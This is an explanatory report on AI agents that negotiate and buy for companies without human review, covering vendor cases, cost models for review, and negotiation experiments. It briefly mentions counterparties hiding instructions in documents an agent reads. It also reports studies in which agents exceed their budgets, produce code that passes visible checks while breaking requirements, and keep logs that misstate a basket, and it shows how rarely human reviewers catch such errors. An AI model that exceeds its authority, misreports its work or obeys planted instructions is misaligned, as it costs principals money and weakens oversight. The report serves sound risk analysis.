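# Risks of Supply-Chain Software That Negotiates and Buys Without Human Review

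## What autonomous purchasing software does, and where human review drops out

Procurement is the work of getting goods and services from outside suppliers. Large companies manage it with software that tracks each request, order, delivery, invoice and payment. From the factory planning systems of the 1980s to the online catalogues of the dot-com years, that software mostly moved forms between people. An employee asked for something, a manager approved the spending, a buyer bargained with the supplier and a clerk paid. Companies now give several of those jobs to AI agents. An agent here is software built on a language model that plans, acts through tools and observes the result in a loop. Lawyers use the word differently, for someone with power to bind another. The agent's principal is the company or person it buys for, and the counterparty is the other side of the deal, whether a person,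 a company or its agent.

Human review means a person approves a particular deal before it binds the company. Spending limits set beforehand and audits done afterward may be useful, but they do not count as human review.

Most companies start with tail spend, the many small purchases that a buying department has too little time to negotiate one by one. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, by Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, reports that Walmart had more than 100,000 suppliers and that about a fifth of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation. Hiring enough buyers to bargain with them would have cost more than the bargaining gained. An agent handling tail spend therefore often takes on a negotiation that would otherwise not have happened.

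### One purchase, from request to payment

Suppose a plant engineer needs about $12,000 worth of conveyor rollers. Under the older routine, she fills in a requisition, an internal purchase request. Her manager approves the spending, and a buyer checks the accounting code, the supplier's record and whether an existing contract covers rollers. Pactum, a vendor of negotiating agents, sells one agent that turns a plain-language message into a coded requisition and another that checks the requisition against company policy. According to a Pactum press release (2026), the checks cover contract terms, preferred suppliers and approved price lists. The software corrects some discrepancies itself and flags others to a buyer. The manager can still approve the spending, but the buyer no longer reads every request.

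The next step is to choose a supplier. The company can use an existing contract, negotiate with the only supplier able to provide the rollers, or hold a competition. The buyer used to decide among these options. Pactum's agent now decides based on the company's written strategy for that class of goods, and in a competition it collects and compares the quotes.

The software then bargains with the supplier, a job buyers once did by telephone and email. In one of Pactum's illustrations, a supplier offers $10,400 with payment due in 45 days, and the agent replies with three offers that trade price against payment date. Human Progress' *Contract Negotiation Bots Could Soon Be on Both Sides of the Table*, an excerpt from the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, describes the same pattern, in which the supplier answers yes or no to perhaps three options. If the terms fall inside the buyer's target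 range, the purchase goes ahead, and otherwise the negotiation continues.

Human review matters most before a purchase order goes out. The order lists the goods and their price, and it usually commits the buyer once the supplier accepts it, so someone in the purchasing department would read the deal first. Pactum's agent plugs into the approval chain of SAP Ariba, a widely used purchasing system, at the step where a buyer would usually review and approve the deal, according to Procurement Magazine's *How Pactum AI Is Rewiring Procurement Negotiations* (2025). A Pactum director told the magazine that the whole process is "touchless" and that deals typically close within a couple of days.

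When the rollers arrive, warehouse staff count them and enter a goods receipt. This is one of the few steps where a person still checks the purchase against the physical goods.

When the supplier's invoice arrives, someone has to compare it with the order, the contract and the goods receipt. ABP Live's *Just Because AI Can Act Independently Doesn't Mean It Should* argues that conventional automation may be enough when everything agrees. Many companies had already automated that part. Mismatches are harder because someone, formerly a clerk or a buyer, must decide whether to accept the discrepancy. Vladimir Keil, chief executive of the purchasing-agent company Lio, said in an October 2026 podcast interview that clean matching is about a fifth of the job. 鲍 wrote up the interview in Chinese in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*. Lio's agents now work on the mismatches.

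Payment is the last step. In PYMNTS's *Tungsten Automation Says Scale Will Keep Humans in the Payment Loop*, a maker of invoice software says that routine supplier payments can go through automatically, while large payments and those involving unusual countries can still go to a person. Some vendors now sell the whole purchasing process as one product. Levelpath launched its Ranger platform in October 2026 to run purchasing from the first request through payment, with people overseeing selected decisions (Lagonsin, 2026, *Levelpath launches Ranger AI for autonomous procurement*). A company that installs such a product has to choose which decisions people will oversee.

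### How an agent works

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), describes an agent as having three parts. The model is a language model, which takes in text and produces text. The harness is ordinary software that runs around the model, turning its output into actions and feeding the results back to it. The scaffold is additional software that gives the model tools, memory and access to other systems.

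For the rollers, the model's input might contain the principal's instructions, the requisition and a list of tools for looking up a contract price, messaging a supplier and creating a purchase order. The model produces a request to look up the price, and the harness runs the lookup and adds the result to the input. The model then produces a message offering $11,400 for payment within 15 days. The harness sends it and adds the supplier's reply to the input. This continues until the model calls the tool that creates the order or the negotiation ends without a deal. Reid and colleagues describe the loop as plan, act, observe, repeat. By "plan" they mean only that the system produces output that people would associate with planning in a human.

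The harness, the software around the model, may also include approval checkpoints, where the loop stops until a person agrees. Because human review is a setting in the harness, a company can remove a checkpoint without changing the model. Two customers of the same vendor can therefore run the same agent, one with the checkpoint and one without.

### What came before language models

Companies bought things without human review long before autonomous purchasing software existed. A reorder rule sends out a fixed order when stock falls below a set level. Employees order whiteboard markers from an approved catalogue, and IBM's *From complexity to clarity* notes that such purchases typically need minimal approval or none. In both cases a person has already settled the supplier and the price, and the program only decides when to buy or how much.

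Negotiation took longer to automate. Researchers spent decades on programs that negotiate by exchanging offers under a fixed protocol. Typically each program scores offers with a formula, such as a weighted sum of price, quantity and delivery date, and follows a set strategy for conceding. These programs can agree only to terms that have a field in the protocol. Commercial tools had similar limits. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, which studied Walmart, Maersk and other companies up to 2023, describes electronic auctions in which as many as 150 suppliers bid for Walmart's business over about two hours. It also describes chatbots that negotiated with small suppliers. Buyers and business managers defined the acceptable trade-offs beforehand, such as a discount in return for earlier payment, and once the chatbot was running "the buyer steps out of the process".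 According to the article, the risk was low because the tools were deterministic and could not produce surprise results.

Unlike a deterministic program, a language-model agent reads and writes ordinary prose, so it can negotiate terms nobody listed in advance, such as two years of exclusivity in return for a lower price. Reid and colleagues add that language models fabricate answers, lose track of long tasks and react to small changes in wording. Walmart's several years of chatbot deals without a human buyer present are therefore good evidence about deterministic programs, but much weaker evidence about agents that compose their own offers.

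Products on the market mix the two designs. According to IEEE Spectrum, Pactum's language models gather information and identify suppliers but do not write new negotiation clauses, and the offers follow parameters set by the client. Anyone evaluating a system should find out which component writes the offer and which one accepts it, because neither can be inferred from the word "agent" on a vendor's website.

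### Three arrangements of oversight

In the most cautious arrangement, the software may do all the research and negotiation, but a person reviews the terms and approves each deal before it binds the company.

In another arrangement, a person sets limits and the agent closes the deal. Anything beyond the limits is blocked or held by guardrails, which are fixed rules that ordinary software enforces outside the language model. Pactum's *Capture savings your team could never reach* describes an agent that asks a supplier for a 2% year-end discount and accepts an offer of 1.5% because it is within the range the buyer set. Nobody reads that deal before it closes. A deal outside the range goes to the buyer's staff.

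In the loosest arrangement, a person only reviews deals after they close, by sampling them or watching a dashboard. The reviewer can't prevent a bad deal, only find it and perhaps undo it. Vendors generally sell this review as an addition to limits, and a sensible company will want both. Whether it is worth having a person approve each deal depends on the size of the purchase and how easily it can be reversed.

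*How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) uses a different scale: assisted, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous. The scale helps show how companies progress, but its middle stage includes both systems where an expert approves every final agreement and systems that accept clauses within set limits. These pose very different risks to the company.

The phrase "human in the loop" can also mean a periodic check, such as a weekly one, rather than human review of each deal. In Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026), Jason Busch of Gain, a company that sells negotiating agents to retailers, advises keeping a human in the loop until trust builds up. He says the human should stay in the loop after that, but the company can choose how often to check in.

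### What companies run in 2025 and 2026

In the best-known case, Walmart's AI negotiates replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval, according to Revilla and Saenz. It is less clear how far the practice extends. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), an academic study of whether such agents avoid costly errors, reports that Pactum's agents work on tail-spend contracts with thousands of Walmart's suppliers, but it cites Pactum's own website for this. Modern Retail relies on the same website. Walmart (2025) was more guarded, saying it was still weighing which actions agents should take alone and where approval remained essential, and that having people and AI work as a team was often the most effective approach.

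Revilla and Saenz report that a human expert at Maersk, the shipping company, approves the final agreement its chatbot negotiates. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, Maersk used the chatbot mainly for inland transport, choosing a supplier for each region in advance and having the chatbot negotiate when a job came up. The article's general remark about buyers stepping out might suggest that nobody approved those deals, but Revilla and Saenz wrote later and about Maersk specifically, so their account is probably the better guide to current practice.

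Revilla and Saenz class Vodafone's negotiations of maintenance and operations contracts as semi-autonomous, with critical decisions under human control, though they do not specify who signs each contract. For tail spend, Vodafone brought in Nomia, whose service combines AI with human purchasing staff (Supply Chain Digital, *Vodafone & Nomia*). The headline of TelcoTitans' *Vodafone puts AI-powered procurement engine on the road to autonomous buying* also suggests that the company's buying is not yet autonomous. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (PYMNTS, 2026) lists Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone as running AI negotiators at scale on binding terms. This is compatible with human control at Vodafone, since a deal binds the company whether or not a person approved it first.

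Pactum's *Indirect procurement Run autonomously* advertises a negotiation for Honeywell, the industrial manufacturer, that saved $65,000 "with zero buyer involvement", one of more than 2,500 autonomous negotiations. Elsewhere, the vendor lists "a buyer checkpoint every time" among its controls. The checkpoint may be optional or may come at another step, and a prospective customer would have to ask Pactum which is the case.

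Newer agents handle purchases that companies previously approved with little scrutiny. Keil said that before agents, large companies did not care about purchases under $50,000, and a supplier who billed one for $40,000 might face no negotiation. Lio's customers start by having a person confirm each move the agent proposes. Later, they let the agent negotiate alone, first on purchases of a few thousand dollars and then on purchases of tens or even hundreds of thousands. Whether a person approves a purchase depends on the customer and the amount. For supply contracts worth hundreds of millions, Lio keeps human specialists involved.

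Keil also argues that even an imperfect negotiating agent carries almost no risk, because the company would otherwise not negotiate at all. This holds if the worst outcome is paying the price the supplier first asked. An agent that can also change the quantity, accept new terms or place the order can leave the company worse off than if it had paid that price.

Amazon's cloud business has added purchasing agents to its software marketplace. UA.News' *Amazon launches AI agents for business software procurement* reports that companies set a budget, permitted categories and rules that send certain purchases to a person, and that the agent buys alone within those rules. An agent building a website might pay for a month of a login service. Duvo.ai, which answers suppliers' price proposals for retailers, is more conservative. Its chief executive told Modern Retail that "you cannot expect this to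 be fully autonomous." Duvo.ai accepts or rejects prices product by product but calls in the retailer when a supplier gets angry or refuses too many offers.

Reported savings need careful reading because they depend on the starting price used and mostly come from vendors. For Walmart's early chatbot, ASCM's *AI Powers Procurement at Walmart* reports deals with 68% of participating suppliers and average savings of 3%, a figure that FOX Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* attributes to Pactum. MIT Sloan Management Review reports savings of 7% to 10% after the same chatbot spread to more countries and larger suppliers. Its figures are the only ones here that don't come from a vendor, but they come from researchers working with the companies concerned. Pactum's current marketing claims average savings of 11% on purchases with competing bids and 5.2% on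 purchases from a single supplier. Yet one of its own case studies, of an unnamed manufacturer, reports $1.2 million saved on $131 million of spending, a saving of only 0.9%. That spending covered more than 11,000 negotiations completed over nearly three years, or about $12,000 per deal.

### An invented company for the calculations

An invented company makes it possible to put numbers on the risks. Its agent may close any purchase under $50,000 without human review. It makes 4,000 deals a year averaging $12,000, so $48 million passes through it annually. It saves 3% against what the company would have paid without negotiating:

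- saving per deal: 0.03 × $12,000 = $360
- saving per year: 4,000 × $360 = $1.44 million

The number and size of the deals are close to those of Pactum's unnamed manufacturer. The 3% savings rate is Pactum's early figure for Walmart and may be too high. At the manufacturer's rate of 0.9%, the company would save only about $110 a deal, or roughly $440,000 a year.

Even at 3% the margin for error is thin. One worthless purchase just under the $50,000 limit wipes out the savings from about 139 ordinary deals. The company can lose money in several ways:

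- Bad deals, in which the agent agrees to terms that leave the company worse off than no deal.
- Unauthorised commitments: promises, orders or contracts outside the authority the company meant to give.
- Manipulation by a counterparty, including instructions hidden in documents the agent reads.
- Spreading errors, when one mistaken order throws off the stock and orders of other firms.
- Misdirected cash, paid to the wrong account or in the wrong amount.
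- Missing records, which leave nobody able to reconstruct what the agent agreed to and on what information.

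## Deciding which purchases need a person's approval

The invented company's only limit is on price, and its agent closes any purchase under $50,000 alone. Price is easy to check but a poor guide to how much harm a mistake would do. The supplier may take back a $45,000 order of standard shelving for a small fee, while a $40 seal of the wrong grade can stop a production line for a day. The company would do better to sort purchases by the likely consequences of a mistake.

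### Sorting the purchases

The company should consider consequences beyond price first. A purchase needs a person's approval, whatever it costs, if the item is a safety part, if the supplier or destination might fall under sanctions, or if a wrong delivery would stop production. The company should list these items and suppliers in advance, because an agent left to judge which parts matter to safety will sometimes get it wrong.

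For everything else, the company should estimate the largest realistic loss and subtract whatever it could recover by reversing the deal. The loss can exceed the expected price, since an agent might order ten times the quantity or agree to a three-year term. If the $12,000 conveyor rollers are a stock item that the supplier takes back for a 15% fee, a mistaken order costs about $1,800. If the supplier cuts them to length, the company loses the full $12,000 because nobody else will want them. A 14-day right of return is also worth little if the crate sits unopened for a month.

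Bad data can mislead both the agent and the person reviewing its orders. If one record counts rollers singly and another counts boxes of ten, the agent may order ten times too many. The reviewer may not notice, because the approval screen usually draws on the same records. The company should fix the data before it lets the agent buy, or have the reviewer check each order against an independent source, such as the engineer's original request.

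A new supplier has no delivery history with the company and may sell on unfamiliar terms. A supplier can also be new to a particular job. *Redesigning Supply Chains for Autonomous AI Agents* (Zhang, 2026) describes a hypothetical manufacturer whose software moves orders to a second supplier during a shortage. The parts arrive on time, but under different warranty and dispute terms. When defects appear weeks later, nobody can say whether the company authorised the substitution.

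Applied to a few purchases, the sorting looks like this:

| Purchase | Likely cost of a mistake | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Stock rollers, usual supplier, $12,000 | $1,800 | Agent |
| Cut-to-length rollers, usual supplier, $12,000 | $12,000 | Depends on the failure rate |
| Stock rollers, first order from a new supplier | Uncertain | Person |
| Seal for the production line, $40 | A day's lost output | Person |

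### Two break-even rules

For the purchases in the middle, a company can calculate whether unreviewed deals save money on average. Let *s* be the average saving on a deal that goes well, *L* how much worse off a bad deal leaves the company than a good one, and *p* the share of deals that go bad. An unreviewed deal then saves *s* − *pL* on average, which is positive as long as *p* is below *s*/*L*.

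The invented company saves $360 a deal. Suppose a bad deal costs it $6,000, half the average purchase. Automation without review then stops saving money once 6% of deals go bad (360 ÷ 6,000). If the company saved only 0.9%, as Pactum's unnamed manufacturer did, that limit would drop to 1.8%.

Suppose a reviewer costs *c* per deal and catches a share *d* of the bad ones. Review then prevents an average loss of *pdL* per deal, so it saves money when *p* is above *c*/(*dL*). At $60 a review and a 70% catch rate, that threshold is 60 ÷ (0.7 × 6,000), or about 1.4%. The $60 covers 45 minutes of a buyer's time at $80 an hour. Reviewing 4,000 deals a year would cost $240,000 and take nearly two full-time employees.

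| Failure rate | Bad deals a year | Net gain without review | Net gain with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 20 | $1,320,000 | $1,164,000 |
| 1% | 40 | $1,200,000 | $1,128,000 |
| 3% | 120 | $720,000 | $984,000 |
| 6% | 240 | $0 | $768,000 |

The table assumes that the reviewer corrects every bad deal they catch and never rejects a good one. If they wrongly reject 5% of the good deals, the lost savings add about $18 to the cost of each review, and the failure rate at which review breaks even rises from 1.4% to about 1.8%.

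Both rules work better when applied separately to each class of purchase than when applied to the company's average. At an overall failure rate of 1%, reviewing every deal costs more than it saves. But suppose 400 of the 4,000 deals involve new suppliers or doubtful data, and these include 24 of the year's 40 bad deals. Reviewing only those 400 costs $24,000 and prevents about $101,000 of losses.

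The software's ability to pick out doubtful deals therefore matters a great deal. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two agent systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. For the invented company, the higher review rate would mean 384 extra reviews a year.

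### Rare losses and repeated errors

The rules treat every bad deal as a $6,000 loss, but some lose far more. In the interview that 鲍 wrote up, Lio's chief executive, Keil, describes a buyer on an aircraft project who misses one email about a part arriving two weeks late, and the project loses hundreds of millions of dollars.

Even a much smaller disaster would change the invented company's figures. Suppose one deal in 10,000 causes a $3 million stoppage. That adds $300 to the expected cost of every deal, and the tolerable rate of ordinary failures falls from 6% to 1%. The company would expect one stoppage every two and a half years, so it has about a two-in-three chance of getting through its first year without one, and its record would then look excellent. The expected cost also doesn't show whether the company could survive a $3 million loss. Purchases that could stop production therefore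 belong on the list for human approval from the start, whatever the measured failure rate.

Errors that repeat across many deals can cost far more in a single year than unrelated errors. Forty unrelated bad deals a year cost $240,000, and the total won't vary much. But the same 1% average could come from a 1-in-20 chance each year that a faulty price file or a software update spoils 800 deals. The company would lose nothing in most years and $4.8 million in a bad one, more than three years' savings.

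Reid and colleagues point out that a company may run many copies of one agent, all of which would share any flaw. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), a study of shopping agents, found that an item's position on the page strongly affected whether an agent chose it, and that the direction of the bias differed between models. A company that switches models could suddenly replace one systematic error with another.

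Review is more valuable than the second rule implies when errors repeat, since catching one can stop all the later copies. A reviewer who spots 13.6% of bad deals has about a 95% chance of catching at least one of 20 identical errors. That assumes the reviews are independent, but a reviewer who finds a wrong price plausible once will probably find it plausible again. Using a second language model as the reviewer has a similar weakness. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

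### How well people catch an agent's mistakes

The 70% catch rate is an assumption, and recent experiments mostly found lower rates. None of those experiments tested purchasing, so they are only a rough guide.

The largest study comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent that asked permission before running commands. Partway through, the vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was using the study to justify replacing human approval with that check, and the testers had no project of their own to protect, so their refusal rate may well be lower than that of people doing their own jobs.

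In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks in which an agent's code sometimes passed the visible checks but broke a stated requirement. Participants fixed the hidden fault in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. Seeing their first-round results before the second round may have helped, and so may practice. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor sign that the review worked.

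Doctors did about as badly. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted patient messages caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors.

Lower catch rates change the second rule considerably:

| Reviewers | Share of errors caught | A $60 review pays above a failure rate of |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed for the invented company | 70% | 1.4% |
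| Dissanayake and colleagues, second round | 51% | 1.9% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, first round | 28% | 3.6% |
| Physicians | 25–33% | 3–4% |
| Anthropic's testers, overall | 13.6% | 7.4% |
| Anthropic's testers after 50 requests | about 5% | 20% |

If reviewers catch 13.6% of bad deals, review pays only above a failure rate of 7.4%, where the agent loses money with or without it. A reviewer must catch more than *c*/*s* of the bad deals before reviewing every purchase can be worthwhile. For the invented company, that threshold is 60 ÷ 360, or one in six. It is lower for larger purchases, such as one in twenty for a $40,000 deal that saves $1,200.

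The rarity of errors, the effort of correcting them and reviewer fatigue all lower the catch rate. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes how errors are harder to notice when they are rare, so reviewers may miss a larger share of the remaining mistakes as the agent improves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistake when doing so took extra work. An approval screen with a one-click "approve" button and a long rejection form encourages the same behaviour. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who tires and found that sending them every action let more danger through than sending them a moderate share, though the simulation assumed this fatigue rather than testing for it.

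Showing an agent's work more clearly may not help reviewers catch many more of its errors. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 people supervise an agent that browses the web. When the task was to compare the cost of annual aquarium passes with daily tickets for a family, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In a food order, the agent's log listed three items in the basket when there were two, and the participant believed the log. The researchers later built a clearer display. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

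Expertise probably helps, though the evidence is mixed. In the programming experiment, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no difference. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), an experiment with 290 people, found that showing a recommendation lowered the amount of evidence people required, and that experts were as susceptible as novices. But the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found people over-trusting automated advice and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks suited to their work, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. A buyer who knows the goods and has time to look should do better than Anthropic's testers, but it would be unwise to assume 70% after dozens of approvals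 in one afternoon.

The company can measure its own reviewers' catch rate by slipping known bad cases into the approval queue, as Reid and colleagues recommend. They also recommend capping each reviewer's workload and having the system slow or pause low-priority agents when the queue exceeds that cap. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that prolonged reliance on agents weakens the skills that oversight needs. They propose rotating reviewers and giving them work that maintains those skills.

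People may review more carefully when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Anthropic's users approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, although this may be because plans contain more to object to. Still, a buyer might do more good by reviewing the software's negotiating strategy for all rollers than by approving each order. Microsoft has argued for sending people only the higher-impact or uncertain actions, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

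### Whether an imperfect negotiator beats none

Keil claims that an imperfect negotiator carries almost no risk where nobody negotiated before. In the first rule, that would make *L* close to zero. This can be true, for example, when the engineer has fixed the supplier, item, quantity and delivery date, and the agent may only ask for a lower price. If it bargains badly, the company pays the $12,000 it would have paid anyway, so even a high failure rate costs almost nothing and human review would waste money. However, suppliers may raise their opening prices once they know an agent will haggle over every invoice, which would shrink the savings.

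The claim fails once the agent can place the order because, as Zhang points out, an order is a commitment. Zhang gives the hypothetical case of software that keeps buying a commodity during a price spike, within its programmed tolerance, until the invoices differ from the expected cost by 12%. The buyer and supplier then argue over whether the agent had authority to buy at that price. If the negotiation had failed and no order had been placed, they would have no purchase to dispute.

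Lio sells this wider kind of agent. *Lio Raises $30M Series A to Bring Agentic AI to Enterprise Procurement* (Lio, 2026) describes agents that compare suppliers, sign up new vendors and "execute purchases end-to-end", replacing "expensive human review". Keil's argument covers only the bargaining. His company is also more careful in practice than his claim suggests, since its customers begin by approving every move.

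The objection is stronger at scale because an agent can repeat the same misreading of a delivery clause in thousands of deals in a week, whereas a person would spoil a few before a colleague noticed. A company that wants Keil's near-zero risk should build an agent that can only lower a price, with ordinary software keeping the other terms fixed.

Where people negotiated before, the fair comparison is between the agent's mistakes and theirs. Keil's missed email is one example of a human mistake. Another is off-contract buying, in which employees ignore the prices their company has already agreed and order elsewhere. An agent tied to the approved contracts could reduce off-contract buying, and the $360 saving doesn't include that benefit.

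Good figures on human error in purchasing are scarce, and some published comparisons are weak. MIT IDE's *How MIT Students Taught AI Agents to Trade* (2026) reports that agents trading fresh produce walked away from 5% of simulated negotiations. It describes this as well below the human rate but does not give that rate. A low walk-away rate is also not clearly good, since an agent that accepts poor terms will rarely walk away.

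A company can compare the agent with its human buyers by having the same people judge a sample of past purchases from each, without knowing which is which. Suppose human buyers make bad deals 2% of the time and the agent 3%, at similar prices, and the agent's extra bad deals cost an average of $60 per purchase. If the agent also saves $60 of a buyer's time per purchase, the savings offset that cost.

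### Extending authority in stages

A new agent has no track record, so the company should start it on one class of goods with familiar suppliers and have a person approve every deal. The produce-trading system is at this stage. A supervisor approves, changes or rejects each deal, and a pilot with real buyers and sellers is still to come. After this stage, the company can let the agent close deals alone up to $5,000, later up to $20,000, and eventually up to the $50,000 limit.

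The agent's record should be based on how its deals turned out, not on how many were approved. A tired reviewer approves nearly everything, so counting approvals would give the agent more authority because reviewers weren't paying attention. Outcomes take longer to learn, since a wrong quantity may show up only at delivery and a poor warranty only when something breaks.

As a rule of thumb, if an agent completes *n* deals without a bad one, the company can be about 95% confident that the agent's true failure rate is below 3/*n*, provided the deals are independent and resemble future ones. Fifty clean deals therefore support a rate below 6%, and about 210 support a rate below 1.4%, at which point review costs more than it saves. A clean record on $5,000 orders is weaker evidence about $50,000 orders, because suppliers have more reason to bargain hard on larger orders.

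No track record of practical length can rule out very rare losses. Ruling out a disaster rate of 1 in 10,000 deals would take 30,000 deals without a disaster, or seven and a half years of the company's purchases. A person should therefore always approve purchases that involve safety parts, sanctions risks or items whose shortage would stop production, however good the agent's record is.

The agent's authority should also shrink when conditions change. A new model or rewritten instructions make its old record partly obsolete, so it should go back at least one stage until it has built a new one. A price shock or shortage justifies the same step for the goods affected. If the agent makes even one unauthorised commitment, the company should suspend unreviewed buying in that class until somebody finds the cause. If the cause could affect other classes, such as a fault in a shared price file, the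 company should suspend unreviewed buying in those too. It then needs buyers who can take over. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving a share of decisions for people even when the agent is doing well, so that the buyers stay in practice.

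## Testing the negotiating agent before it may close deals

Before the agent deals with any real supplier, the company can have it negotiate with simulated ones. A mistake then wastes only a little computing time, and the company can run thousands of negotiations without waiting a year for 4,000 real purchases. Before testing, the company has to decide what counts as a bad deal and how many trials it needs to show that bad deals are rare enough.

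### What to measure

The most important measure is the share of loss-making deals, which leave the principal worse off than no deal. A low price doesn't rule them out, because the contract also sets the quantity. Suppose a retailer pays a total of *T* for *q* units that cost the supplier *c* each, and resells them at *r* each. Liang and Xu, in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, calculate the two profits as:

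- buyer's profit = *r* × E[min(*D*, *q*)] − *T*
- supplier's profit = *T* − *c* × *q*

*D* is customer demand, which the buyer can only estimate. E[min(*D*, *q*)] is the average number of units the buyer will sell, since it cannot sell more than customers want or more than it has bought. Unsold units are worth nothing.

In their experiment the retail price is $60 and the supplier's cost is $30. A buyer with weak demand faces average demand of 40 units, with a standard deviation of 10. Suppose the supplier offers that buyer 80 units at $32 each. The price is barely above cost and about half the retail price, but the buyer loses money:

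- payment: 80 × $32 = $2,560
- expected revenue: 40 × $60 = $2,400
- buyer's profit: $2,400 − $2,560 = −$160

The buyer would do better to pay $40 each for 40 units. Demand sometimes falls short of 40, so the buyer would sell about 36 on average. It would take in about $2,160, pay $1,600 and earn a profit of about $560. An agent scored on unit price alone would pick the deal that loses $160.

A bulk discount can also lose a company money on goods it uses itself. If a plant needs 20 conveyor rollers and can get them elsewhere for $600 each, accepting an offer of 40 rollers at $400 each means spending $16,000 instead of $12,000. The plant loses $4,000 unless it eventually uses the other 20.

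A deal can also be better than no deal and still be a poor one. If a rival supplier has quoted $11,500 for the same rollers and the agent pays $12,000, it has overpaid by $500. The test should give the agent rival quotes or list prices and record how often it pays more than it had to.

Delay is the number of rounds of offers before the two sides agree. Deadlock means they reach the round limit with neither a deal nor a refusal. Two agents can exchange offers in seconds, so delay matters mainly when a price is about to expire or a person has to answer each offer.

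The last measure is the buyer's share of the total gain. In the 40-unit deal, the buyer makes about $560 and the supplier $400, so the buyer gets 58% of the $960 total. An agent could avoid every loss-making deal and still leave most of the gain to the supplier.

### How often agents agree to losses

Early experiments found that agents broke their price limits even when they only had to compare two numbers. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over cars, electronics and houses. The buyer had a budget, the seller knew the wholesale cost, and both had instructions to refuse any deal that broke those limits. Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases and sold below cost in 7.9%. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the figures were 6.3% and 5.8%. OpenAI's o3, a much stronger model, still exceeded its budget in 2.7% of cases. Some of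 the budgets were deliberately too low for any sensible deal, and none of the models overspent when the budget was at or above the retail price.

Generous budgets caused a different problem. Some buyers told the seller how much they could spend, the seller raised its offers towards that figure, and the buyer paid more than the list price. Buyers with larger budgets also accepted offers sooner. The average discount was nearly 9 percentage points higher at the best-performing budget level than at the worst. The invented company should therefore not tell its agent that it can spend $50,000 when it is buying $12,000 worth of rollers. The $50,000 limit belongs in a guardrail, and the agent's instructions should contain a target for that purchase.

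Zhu and colleagues also found deadlocks, mostly among weaker buyers with low budgets. These buyers kept asking for a discount after the seller had stated its lowest price, until the 30-round limit ended the conversation.

Newer models do much better, at least in a simple setting. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models, with a flagship, a mid-tier model and an older baseline from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a supplier took turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds. Only the buyer knew whether demand was strong, averaging 80 units, or weak, averaging 40. Both agents' prompts included the profit formulas and an instruction to reject any deal that would lose them money.

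The main part of the experiment consisted of 2,160 negotiations in which each model bargained with a copy of itself:

| Negotiators | Loss-making deals | Share of possible gain achieved | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship models | 0.0% | 98.9% | 3.25 |
| Mid-tier models | 0.6% | 96.4% | 2.93 |
| Baseline models | 19.2% | 91.0% | 2.75 |
| Equilibrium benchmark | None | 100% | 1.25 |

The benchmark, a Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium, describes two fully rational negotiators. Each makes its best move given what the other's offers reveal about demand. When the buyer makes the first offer, they settle in the first round. When the supplier makes it, a buyer with strong demand accepts, and a buyer with weak demand makes a counteroffer that the supplier accepts in the second round. The average across these cases is 1.25 rounds.

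The agents took 2.98 rounds on average, partly because suppliers making the first offer usually proposed about 60 units, which was halfway between the two demand levels and suited neither kind of buyer. When each extra round reduced the value of a deal, the agents kept 66.2% of the possible gain, compared with 96.4% for the benchmark. But Liang and Xu treat this as a stress test, and a company whose agents settle within a minute would lose very little.

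The loss-making deals are more worrying. If the invented company's agent failed as often as the baseline models, it would make 768 of them a year, compared with 24 at the mid-tier rate. The baseline failure rate is more than three times the 6% at which unreviewed buying stops saving money.

Most of the baseline failures came from GPT-4o-mini, which had a failure rate of 36.2%, and Qwen2.5-14B, which had a rate of 20.0%. Neither is a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before answering. The third baseline model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, can reason and had a failure rate of 2.9%. The two worst models were also among the oldest, so reasoning may not fully explain the difference. In 109 of the 138 loss-making deals, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods, and in the other 29 the supplier sold below cost.

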